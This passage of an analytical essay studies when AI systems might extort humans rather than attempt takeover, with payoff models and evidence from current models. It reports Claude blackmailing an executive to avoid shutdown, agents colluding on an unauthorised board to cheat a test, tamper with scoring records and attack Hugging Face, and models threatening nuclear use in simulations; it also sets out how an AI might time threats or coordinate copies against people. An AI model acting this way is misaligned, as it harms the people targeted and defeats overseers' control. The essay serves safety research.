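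Some people have suggested that humans could make a similar threat against a hostile AI. Humans would promise that, if they survived, they would run many copies of the AI and give the copies low rewards unless the original had spared humanity. They expect the AI to spare humanity because it couldn't tell whether it was one of the copies. Soares replies that the humans would have to be able to tell whether the AI gives in to threats, see that it doesn't, and spend resources punishing it anyway. If they make the threat because it might work, they have no reason to carry it out against an AI that plainly doesn't give in.

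### Whether humans would give in

Even if the AI convinces people that it is committed, giving in may be worse for them than the size of the demand suggests, because it makes the AI stronger and the AI may come back for more. If humans are certain to suffer a harm of 5 by refusing, they would rather give up 4 once. But if they think there is more than a one in four chance that they'll have to give up another 4 later, they should refuse. The AI would have to bind itself not to repeat the demand, and humans would have as much trouble verifying that as verifying the threat. Fearon's rising state has the same problem, because it can't convincingly promise to be generous once it is stronger.

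But an AI can threaten a single executive or official instead of humanity as a whole. That person may lose a lot by refusing and little by handing over something that belongs to an employer. Even if a government has a firm policy against paying extortionists, a frightened engineer might still give an AI a password. Many copies of an AI could also approach different people at once. If each copy gains 4 when it succeeds and loses 2 when it fails, and the copies have no better use for their time, they would profit overall if more than a third of them succeeded. So people's collective interest in refusing is not a strong reason to expect each of them to refuse.

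### Threats, takeover and cooperation

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 10 to the AI and a failed attempt costs it 2. If it succeeds with probability $s$, attempting a takeover is worth

$$10s-2(1-s)=12s-2.$$

The threat described above, which demands 4, costs 2 if it fails and succeeds with probability 0.6, is worth 1.6. It beats takeover only if $12s-2$ is below 1.6, that is, if $s$ is below 0.3. If the AI could instead earn 0.5 by cooperating, a threat that succeeds with probability $q$ must also satisfy

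$$4q-2(1-q)>0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q>\frac{2.5}{6}\approx 42\%.$$

More generally, on these numbers the threat must be more than twice as likely to succeed as the takeover. Both probabilities should rise as the AI becomes more capable. The ones in this table are only illustrations:

| AI's power | Chance of takeover $s$ | Chance that threat works $q$ | Value of takeover | Value of threat | Value of cooperation |
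| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 1% | 10% | −1.88 | −1.40 | 0.50 |
| Middling | 20% | 60% | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Strong | 60% | 90% | 5.20 | 3.40 | 0.50 |
| Dominant | 99% | 100% | 9.88 | 4.00 | 0.50 |

The weak AI cooperates because it can't do enough harm to frighten anyone. The dominant one has no need to ask for 4 when it can take 10. Only the middling AI does best by making a threat. (A dominant AI might still demand that humans surrender, if fighting them would destroy much of what it wanted. But that is really a takeover carried out by threat.)

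Carlsmith analyses an AI's incentives in a similar way, by comparing its best rogue option with its best non-rogue one. He uses the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with 10 million dollars. Her decision depends on four things:

- how satisfied she is with her job;
- how much she wants 10 million dollars if she has to live on the run (her ambition);
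- how much she dislikes lying and stealing (her inhibition);
- how much she fears getting caught.

Threatening harm is another way for an AI to go rogue, with a smaller payoff than takeover. The AIs in the table have no inhibitions. If the middling AI had an inhibition against threatening people equivalent to a loss of 1.2, a threat would be worth only 0.4 to it, and it would cooperate. The strong AI would need an inhibition greater than 4.7 to keep it from attempting a takeover. So fairly mild inhibitions, or somewhat better rewards for cooperating, might prevent threats from an AI of middling power, but they wouldn't stop a much stronger one from attempting a takeover.

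Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI takeover pay too little attention to such details. They usually assume an AI that can take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI has little to fear from failure, and if it objects to lying, it can find a way to take over without lying. If takeover is difficult, the usefulness of power is not enough to show that an AI would seek it. Tarsney likewise finds instrumental convergence most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It is much less informative about a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want. Threats are most useful in that kind of world, so the general arguments for power-seeking help relatively little in predicting them.

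The table also leaves out time. An AI that makes a threat reveals that it is hostile, and humans may respond by shutting it down. Suppose an AI with little chance of taking over this year expects a 50% chance next year, when an attempt would be worth 4. It could get 1.6 from a threat today, which is 40% of 4, so it should wait if it has more than a 40% chance of lasting until next year without being replaced or modified. An AI that expects its developers to replace it in a few months has more reason to act now.

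### Paying an AI to cooperate

Humans can also make threats less attractive by paying more for cooperation. If cooperation were worth 1 instead of 0.5 in the example, a threat would have to succeed at least half the time to be worth making. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes paying AI systems for their work so that misaligned ones, which have goals their developers didn't intend, have something to lose by rebelling.

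An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would be too expensive to pay. If it had an even chance of taking over the universe, it would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. The proposal is therefore to train AI systems to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. The main example is an AI whose utility from having $w$ dollars is

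$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}.$$

The function $u$ never exceeds 1, so the AI values the whole universe only slightly more than a few hundred dollars. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that there is a 51% chance humans would pay it as promised. It will cooperate for about 394 dollars, because 0.51 × $u(394)$ is just over 0.50. As a continuing wage, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day. But if the AI is nearly certain that it could take over, humans can't make payment even more certain, so this approach also works best with AIs of limited power.

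Such an AI cares far more about how likely it is to be paid than about how much. That makes it reluctant to gamble on taking over the world, but it could also make small, reliable threats attractive. A demand for 1,000 dollars that succeeds 60% of the time, and leaves it with nothing otherwise, has a utility of about 0.6. No payment that the AI considers only 51% likely can match that, however large. But if the AI is 95% sure of receiving its 394 dollars, a threat has to work more than 93% of the time to be the better option. So humans' record of paying what they promise matters a great deal. *Risk-Averse AIs* also warns that an AI made too risk-averse might prefer a 99% chance of stealing 10 dollars to a 51% chance of earning 394.

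Paying AI systems to cooperate would encourage them to make threats if the wage rose with an AI's ability to rebel, but not if each received a flat wage, because threatening wouldn't get an AI any more. With 95% trust, the AI in the example needs about $75 to give up a 50% chance of taking over, and about $185 to give up an 80% chance. If developers always paid the minimum, an AI that wanted a higher wage would have a reason to seem dangerous, and it wouldn't have to make an explicit threat. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every running copy of an AI, and paying many times the minimum, mainly to provide a margin for error. This would also make it easier to keep wages independent of how dangerous each AI seems. Developers would still have to refuse any AI that threatened harm to get more.

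In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader raised a similar concern about paying AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned. The reader argued that if employers paid workers to confess to joining the communist party, some would join in order to confess. The reply was that developers would pay the AI first. They might give it $1,000 to spend as it likes and learn about its goals from what it buys, so it would earn nothing extra by having bad goals.

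A risk-averse AI might also be vulnerable to threats from others. Suppose an adversary threatens to bomb its data centre unless it helps him. Its developers can threaten to stop its wages if it does help, and they can monitor it much better than he can. On one simple model, the AI compares how strongly each side's response depends on its behaviour. If refusing would make the adversary five times as likely to attack, but helping him would make the AI nine times as likely to have no money to repair the damage, it should refuse. This protects the AI only if money can repair the damage. If the adversary threatens something irreversible, the AI may give in even to a threat that he probably won't carry out.

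### Threats between AI systems

AI systems that exchange source code may be much better than humans at verifying each other's commitments. A threatener could then prove that it was committed to its threat, but its target could prove just as well that it would refuse. Soares strongly suspects that LDT agents wouldn't give in to threats, given the opponents they are likely to meet, because if they did, others would turn themselves into something like the rock with "$9" painted on it. But verification comes too late if both sides commit before inspecting each other, as in a commitment race.

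Humans might not be able to take part in such dealings. Soares imagines an AI that keeps a password in an obscure part of its mind. A superintelligence that inspects the AI can find the password, which proves that it understands the AI well enough to be worth cooperating with. Humans can't find it, so the AI cheats them without losing the cooperation of those who can.

Carlsmith points out that AI systems might work together against humans because they want the same things, or because they have made a deal that each expects to gain from. Even copies of one model could have competing goals if each wanted power only for itself. If several AI systems with different goals can take over only together, they have to agree on how to divide the gains, and any member whose help is essential can threaten to inform the humans unless it gets more. Threats could therefore break up a conspiracy before it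 did any harm. But if AI systems are negotiating for rival governments or companies, the harm they threaten may fall on people who aren't involved.

### How threats compare with ordinary takeover

Someone who expects a superintelligent AI to overpower humans easily may think extortion is too unlikely to be worth much preparation. Soares responds to most proposals for bargaining with such an AI by arguing that it would take control of the humans instead. On this view, developers should focus on making AI systems that don't want to take over, since such systems probably won't want to blackmail anyone either.

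Prioritizing takeover over extortion is reasonable if AI systems pass quickly from weak to dominant. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over alone if progress were extremely fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, some of them guarding against a takeover, and rival developers might not be far behind. There could then be a long period in which an AI had little chance of taking over but a good chance of frightening someone with a threat. Even if a developer correctly established that an AI couldn't take over during that period, the AI might still be able to extort something.

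An AI that seeks power by threatening humans has to tell them what it wants and what it will do if they refuse. Unless the threatened harm is overwhelming, they can then act on this warning, which they would not get from an AI planning a takeover in secret.

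## What present AI systems do when they bargain, threaten or are threatened

Some present AI systems have made threats in tests, and some turn down money in bargaining games, but neither behavior proves that they follow a threshold policy. An agent with such a policy fixes its demand in advance and will inflict the harm after a refusal, even if nobody else is watching. Other agents threaten only because a threat looks useful at the time, and may well drop it once the target refuses. The difference is visible mainly after a refusal, and few tests continue past that point.

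Nearly all the evidence comes from large language models, which are trained first to predict human text and then to act as assistants.

### What models say about Newcomb's problem

The standard test of how models reason about such problems is DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them, and he and his colleagues published an early version of the set in 2024. According to the research institute Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and a model that guessed at random would get 40% of those right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

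*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a question about whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before playing the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. The mask helps her if she follows evidential decision theory (EDT). Without it, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, so the predictor would leave the second one empty. If she wore it, she would take only that box, and the predictor would fill it.

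*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that, in the 2024 work, models that did better on the questions with correct answers were also more likely to take one box. The post also describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box, and the six that also answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives both answers, though a sophisticated follower of EDT might too.

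The post's author then cut the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, which the author took as a sign that they hadn't been reasoning from principle. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, FDT and EDT both recommend switching. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. One box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok 4 calculated the same figures but still took one box, which none of the main theories recommends at that accuracy. It may have been repeating the well-known answer to the original problem.

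*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that two later models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose functional decision theory (FDT) 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. FDT can recommend threats that causal decision theory wouldn't. Whether an FDT agent makes threats depends on what it believes about its targets, and Newcomb's problem doesn't test those beliefs.

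It is also unclear how much a model's stated theory influences what it does. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, which describes a similar informal test from June 2025, warns that the reasons an AI gives may not be its actual reasons. The seven models learned from much of the same text, and some may have learned from each other's output, so their agreement isn't seven independent pieces of evidence. Their answers show that models can give the arguments for choosing policies and mostly accept them in discussion, but are little evidence of whether a model would hold to a demand.

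### What they accept and what they refuse

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), six models played the ultimatum game for stakes between $10 and $10,000. They made offers as proposers and, as responders, named the lowest share they would accept.

| Model | Lowest share it says it would accept | Average share it offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (large) | 10.0% | 44.1% |
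| Gemma 3 | 11.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 16.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (small) | 36.3% | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 62.3% |

GPT-5 mini comes close to the causal solution in both roles. None of the six models holds out for close to 9 dollars out of 10, and all of them offer more on average than their stated minimum.

The results vary a lot around the averages. The small Llama model accepts no less than half of the money, except when it plays for itself against another AI, when it accepts almost any offer. DeepSeek's minimum share falls by almost 7 percentage points each time the stakes rise tenfold. A responder would behave this way if it disliked small shares but disliked losing a lot of money even more, whereas one with a fixed threshold would require the same share at every stake.

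Naming a minimum also has no consequences for a model, so it might name one share and accept another. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve small models respond to actual offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100. A responder that refused an offer got nothing in the ordinary version of the game and 40 points in the other version. A responder maximizing only its points would accept every offer in the ordinary version and refuse any offer below 40 in the other.

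When refusing an offer paid 40 points, only one of the twelve models put its threshold in the right place. It was a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the only one in the group specially trained in reasoning. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when refusing would have paid 40. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. When refusing paid 40, it refused offers of up to 30 but still accepted 33 and 37. People in experiments often refuse offers below about a third of the total, so Bin Tareaf concludes that Qwen3-32B had memorised the human threshold and wasn't responding to the payoffs.

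Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, including even splits, and so earned almost nothing. Confusion seems to explain this better than a policy like that of the updateless responder, who refuses 5 dollars because she is holding out for 9. Her policy makes sense only if proposers adjust to it, and these offers came from a fixed schedule. Gemma 2 also offered only 22 points on average as proposer, so two copies of it would hardly ever reach a deal.

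### Paying to punish

Bin Tareaf's other relevant game let models hurt each other. Each round, four players got 20 points each and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which gave every player 0.4 points for each point in it. In one version, the players could then spend points to punish each other, and each point spent took three from the player punished, so $c$ is 1 and $h$ is 3 in the terms used for threats. When people play this game, the option to punish raises contributions.

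The typical model punished somebody in 97% of its runs, but the models gained little from it. Contributions in the final round fell for four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, and the models that spent the most on punishment tended to have the largest falls. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

Some models, then, will spend points to harm others even when the harm brings no concession. Total spending doesn't show whom they punished, so it can't establish whether they were enforcing a threshold. A player that punished anyone who gave less than half would have been following something like a threshold policy, though an unannounced one. But a player could also have spent points because the rules mentioned punishment, without enforcing any threshold. The falling contributions suggest that the other players didn't treat the punishment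 as a demand they could meet.

### Blackmail to avoid a shutdown

The best-known threat by a language model comes from a test that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described in 2025. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's account. Claude found that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and sent him a message threatening to tell his wife and his superiors. Models from other developers also behaved badly in such tests, and Anthropic took this consistency as a sign of a more general risk. At the time, the company knew of no case outside testing.

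This case has all the parts of a threat, since Claude demanded that the executive leave it running and threatened him with a harm he had strong reasons to avoid. He was also the kind of target the previous section described, because he stood to lose a lot personally by refusing.

But the threat looks improvised. Claude came across the secret and the planned shutdown in the same situation and had little time to act. It hadn't told anyone in advance what it would do to people who tried to shut it down, so the executive couldn't have taken that into account when he made his plan. If he had shut Claude down anyway, it couldn't have exposed him unless it had arranged for something else to send the message. An agent that had thought about its policy beforehand would have seen the need for that.

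Anthropic notes that these experiments let models respond to an imminent action, and that one could also imagine models acting against people who might become a threat later. A model that warned all its developers never to attempt a shutdown, and prepared to punish anyone who did, would be much closer to a threshold policy. A single message sent on the day of the shutdown shows that a model can recognise and use leverage, but not what it would do after a refusal.

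### Simulated nuclear crises

A longer game gives models more chances to follow through. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one, without seeing the other's choice for that turn. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

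At least one model made nuclear threats or displays in every game, and both did in 95% of games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, when a rule that simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices.

These threats rarely worked. After a move at the nuclear level, the other side reduced its aggression only 25% of the time, and only 18% when the move involved actually using nuclear weapons. Even when models reduced their aggression, they did not concede anything. No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

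By the earlier formula, a threat that works a quarter of the time is worth making only if the agent would gain more than three times as much from the concession as it would lose by carrying out the threat. If targets never concede, no threat that the agent would lose by carrying out is worth making. An agent that chose its policy in advance and knew whom it would face would not have made threats, though the models might have had no way to know this at the start.

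When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it said it would. Its less aggressive actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. When it escalated further, it usually did more than it had announced. Payne regards this as a sophisticated strategy, and it won Claude many games. But it is nearly the opposite of a threshold policy. A threatener has no reason to understate what it will do, because a target that doesn't foresee the harm won't make a concession to avoid it, even if the surprise can win a war.

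Claude threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 64% of its games but never launched an all-out strategic war. It may have been bluffing, or the games may have ended before it had to decide whether to follow through.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied more with the circumstances than the other two models' did. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against them. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, sometimes with a sudden attack near the end. Before one such attack, it had behaved cautiously for 18 turns, and Gemini expected it to stay below the nuclear threshold. The attack looks like a decision made under pressure, because if GPT-5.2 had planned all along to attack unless it got its way by the last turn, it would have done better to tell its opponent. Payne acknowledges that each deadline came with its own scenario, so other features of those scenarios may account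 for part of the change.

Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict, citing a game between two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible and finished in seven turns. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single game, and two copies of GPT-5.2 that found each other just as credible played for 40 turns.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was real, not role-play in an invented story. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

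In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with its records. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents also used the board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted several days.

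The agents engaged in a limited kind of power-seeking by taking access they weren't supposed to have, apparently while trying to do well on a test. They demanded nothing from Hugging Face and didn't threaten it, so this was neither a threshold policy nor an improvised threat. It fits the earlier point, in comparing threats with takeover, that an agent has little reason to ask for what it can take.

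The incident bears on one premise of the argument about extortion. Many copies of a model worked together for days without being told to. If copies can coordinate to cheat, they could presumably also coordinate to make a demand, and a threat from a thousand agents may be more frightening than one from a single agent. But these agents had a common interest in a high score, and agreeing on how to divide what they extorted could be harder.

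### Prompts, roles and the suspicion of a test

Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse what a model does. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions listed in the prompt, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points. When he asked Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering, its cooperation rate fell by 99 points. Both models are small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

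A threshold policy has to stay the same under changes like these. If a model demands 6 when the prompt lists the options in one order and 3 when it lists them in the other, nobody can foresee its demand, so the demand gives it no bargaining power. The instability is therefore some evidence that present models don't have such policies of their own. It is less reassuring about the products that people build from them, because a company can write "never accept less than 60%" into a prompt, or have ordinary software reject any lower offer. The resulting agent has a fixed demand whatever the model would do by itself, and it also threatens others if the company tells it to harm anyone who refuses.

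Role-play makes the crisis simulations hard to interpret. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. In that role, Gemini and a copy of Claude each wrote that their reputation for unpredictability was a useful tool, but they may have been following the prompt. The model mattered as well as the role, since Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none. In some scenarios, Payne also warned the leaders that they could lose their allies or their regime if they backed down, which may partly explain why nobody conceded anything.

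A model may also behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested. It might behave better than it otherwise would, which would make tests underestimate how often models threaten people, or it might play the villain because the story seems to call for one, which would make tests overestimate it. Researchers can't use the rate of blackmail in a test to predict the rate in ordinary use without knowing which of these is more common.

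Asking models whether they recognise a test isn't much help. When Bin Tareaf asked his models to name the classic experiments behind his games, their answers didn't predict how they played. A model can evidently repeat a learned pattern of play without being able to say where it comes from. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating was always better for the player, including in the last round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as people do in the ordinary version, where defecting benefits the player.

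### Learning from opponents who give way

Present models may not have threshold policies, but further training could produce them. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and an algorithm makes the behaviour in its more successful attempts more likely. A model that practises bargaining against opponents who give way might therefore learn to threaten them.

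The Kimi experiment shows why the scoring method matters. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 attempts, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that did better than the group.

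Suppose eight of the 16 attempts cooperate. A cooperator faces seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it averages

$$\frac{7\times 1+8\times(-1)}{15}\approx-0.07,$$

while a defector faces eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages

$$\frac{8\times 2+7\times 0}{15}\approx 1.07.$$

Training therefore favours defection, even though all 16 copies would get 1 each if they cooperated and nothing if they defected. The scoring holds the other copies' choices fixed, as CDT does.

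After the training, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while two changed the other way. The researchers stress that they made the effect as easy as possible to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train their products on such games directly. The effect may also be easy to reverse.

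Kimi made no threats in this experiment, but training with the same scoring should produce a model that bluffs. Such a model might demand 6 points and lose 1 if it inflicts the harm it threatens. If the target refuses, an attempt that carries out the threat scores −1, while one that drops it scores 0. Training would therefore reinforce the demand whenever targets give in and discourage the model from following through when they don't.

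To learn to carry out its threats, the model would need a score that includes the benefits of doing so. That could happen if it met several targets in one attempt and the later ones saw how it treated the earlier ones. Harming a target lowers the score by 1, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the next target pays 6 by more than one-sixth (about 17 percentage points). Developers would create these conditions by training models in long negotiations with the same partners, or in markets where everyone's record is visible. A model might then learn to enforce its demands without having any theory about policies, and might continue when nobody is watching.

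By contrast, a model trained against opponents who always gave way would learn to demand a lot without ever meeting a refusal. This training wouldn't teach it how to respond to one, so its response would have to come from something else it had learned.

### Human vengefulness and trained harmlessness

One possible explanation is that models imitate human text, which contains a great deal of revenge. People carry out threats from anger or pride, and they write novels, histories and strategy manuals about it. A model could therefore punish a refusal without working out whether doing so is a good policy. In one of Payne's games, Claude reasoned that if it backed down, its rivals everywhere would learn that it gives in to pressure. Politicians said similar things throughout the Cold War. Qwen3-32B's refusal of offers up to 30 may be a milder case, in which the model copies a human threshold.

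Models seem to imitate people inconsistently, though. In Bin Tareaf's tests, models often started the public-goods game contributing about as much as people do, but none finished close to human levels. They punished each other as people do, but without the same results. The models in Araujo and Uhlig's study ranged from almost perfectly selfish to far more generous than a typical person. So a model trained on text about vengeance won't necessarily act vengefully, and a prompt that casts it as an angry leader may affect its behaviour more than that text does.

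Developers also train models to be helpful and to avoid harming people, which should make threats less likely. When the large Llama model played for itself against another AI for $10, it gave away almost everything. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this training explains such generous offers. GPT-5.2 kept looking for limited and controlled options in the nuclear crises, even when it was attacking.

GPT-5.2's attacks near the deadline suggest that its restraint is not very robust. Developers who had watched it only in games without a deadline would have thought it too passive to be dangerous. Claude had also been through Anthropic's safety training before it tried to blackmail the executive. Training against harm may work well in the situations developers anticipate but less well in others.

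Agreeable models can also encourage threats from others. GPT-5.2's opponents escalated because they learned that it would hold back. The threatener in the running example profits even if half of its targets never give in, so a person or program that often met such models would have good reason to keep threatening them. If developers train their models never to make threats but don't teach them when to refuse to give in to them, the models won't threaten anyone but will be targets for those who do.
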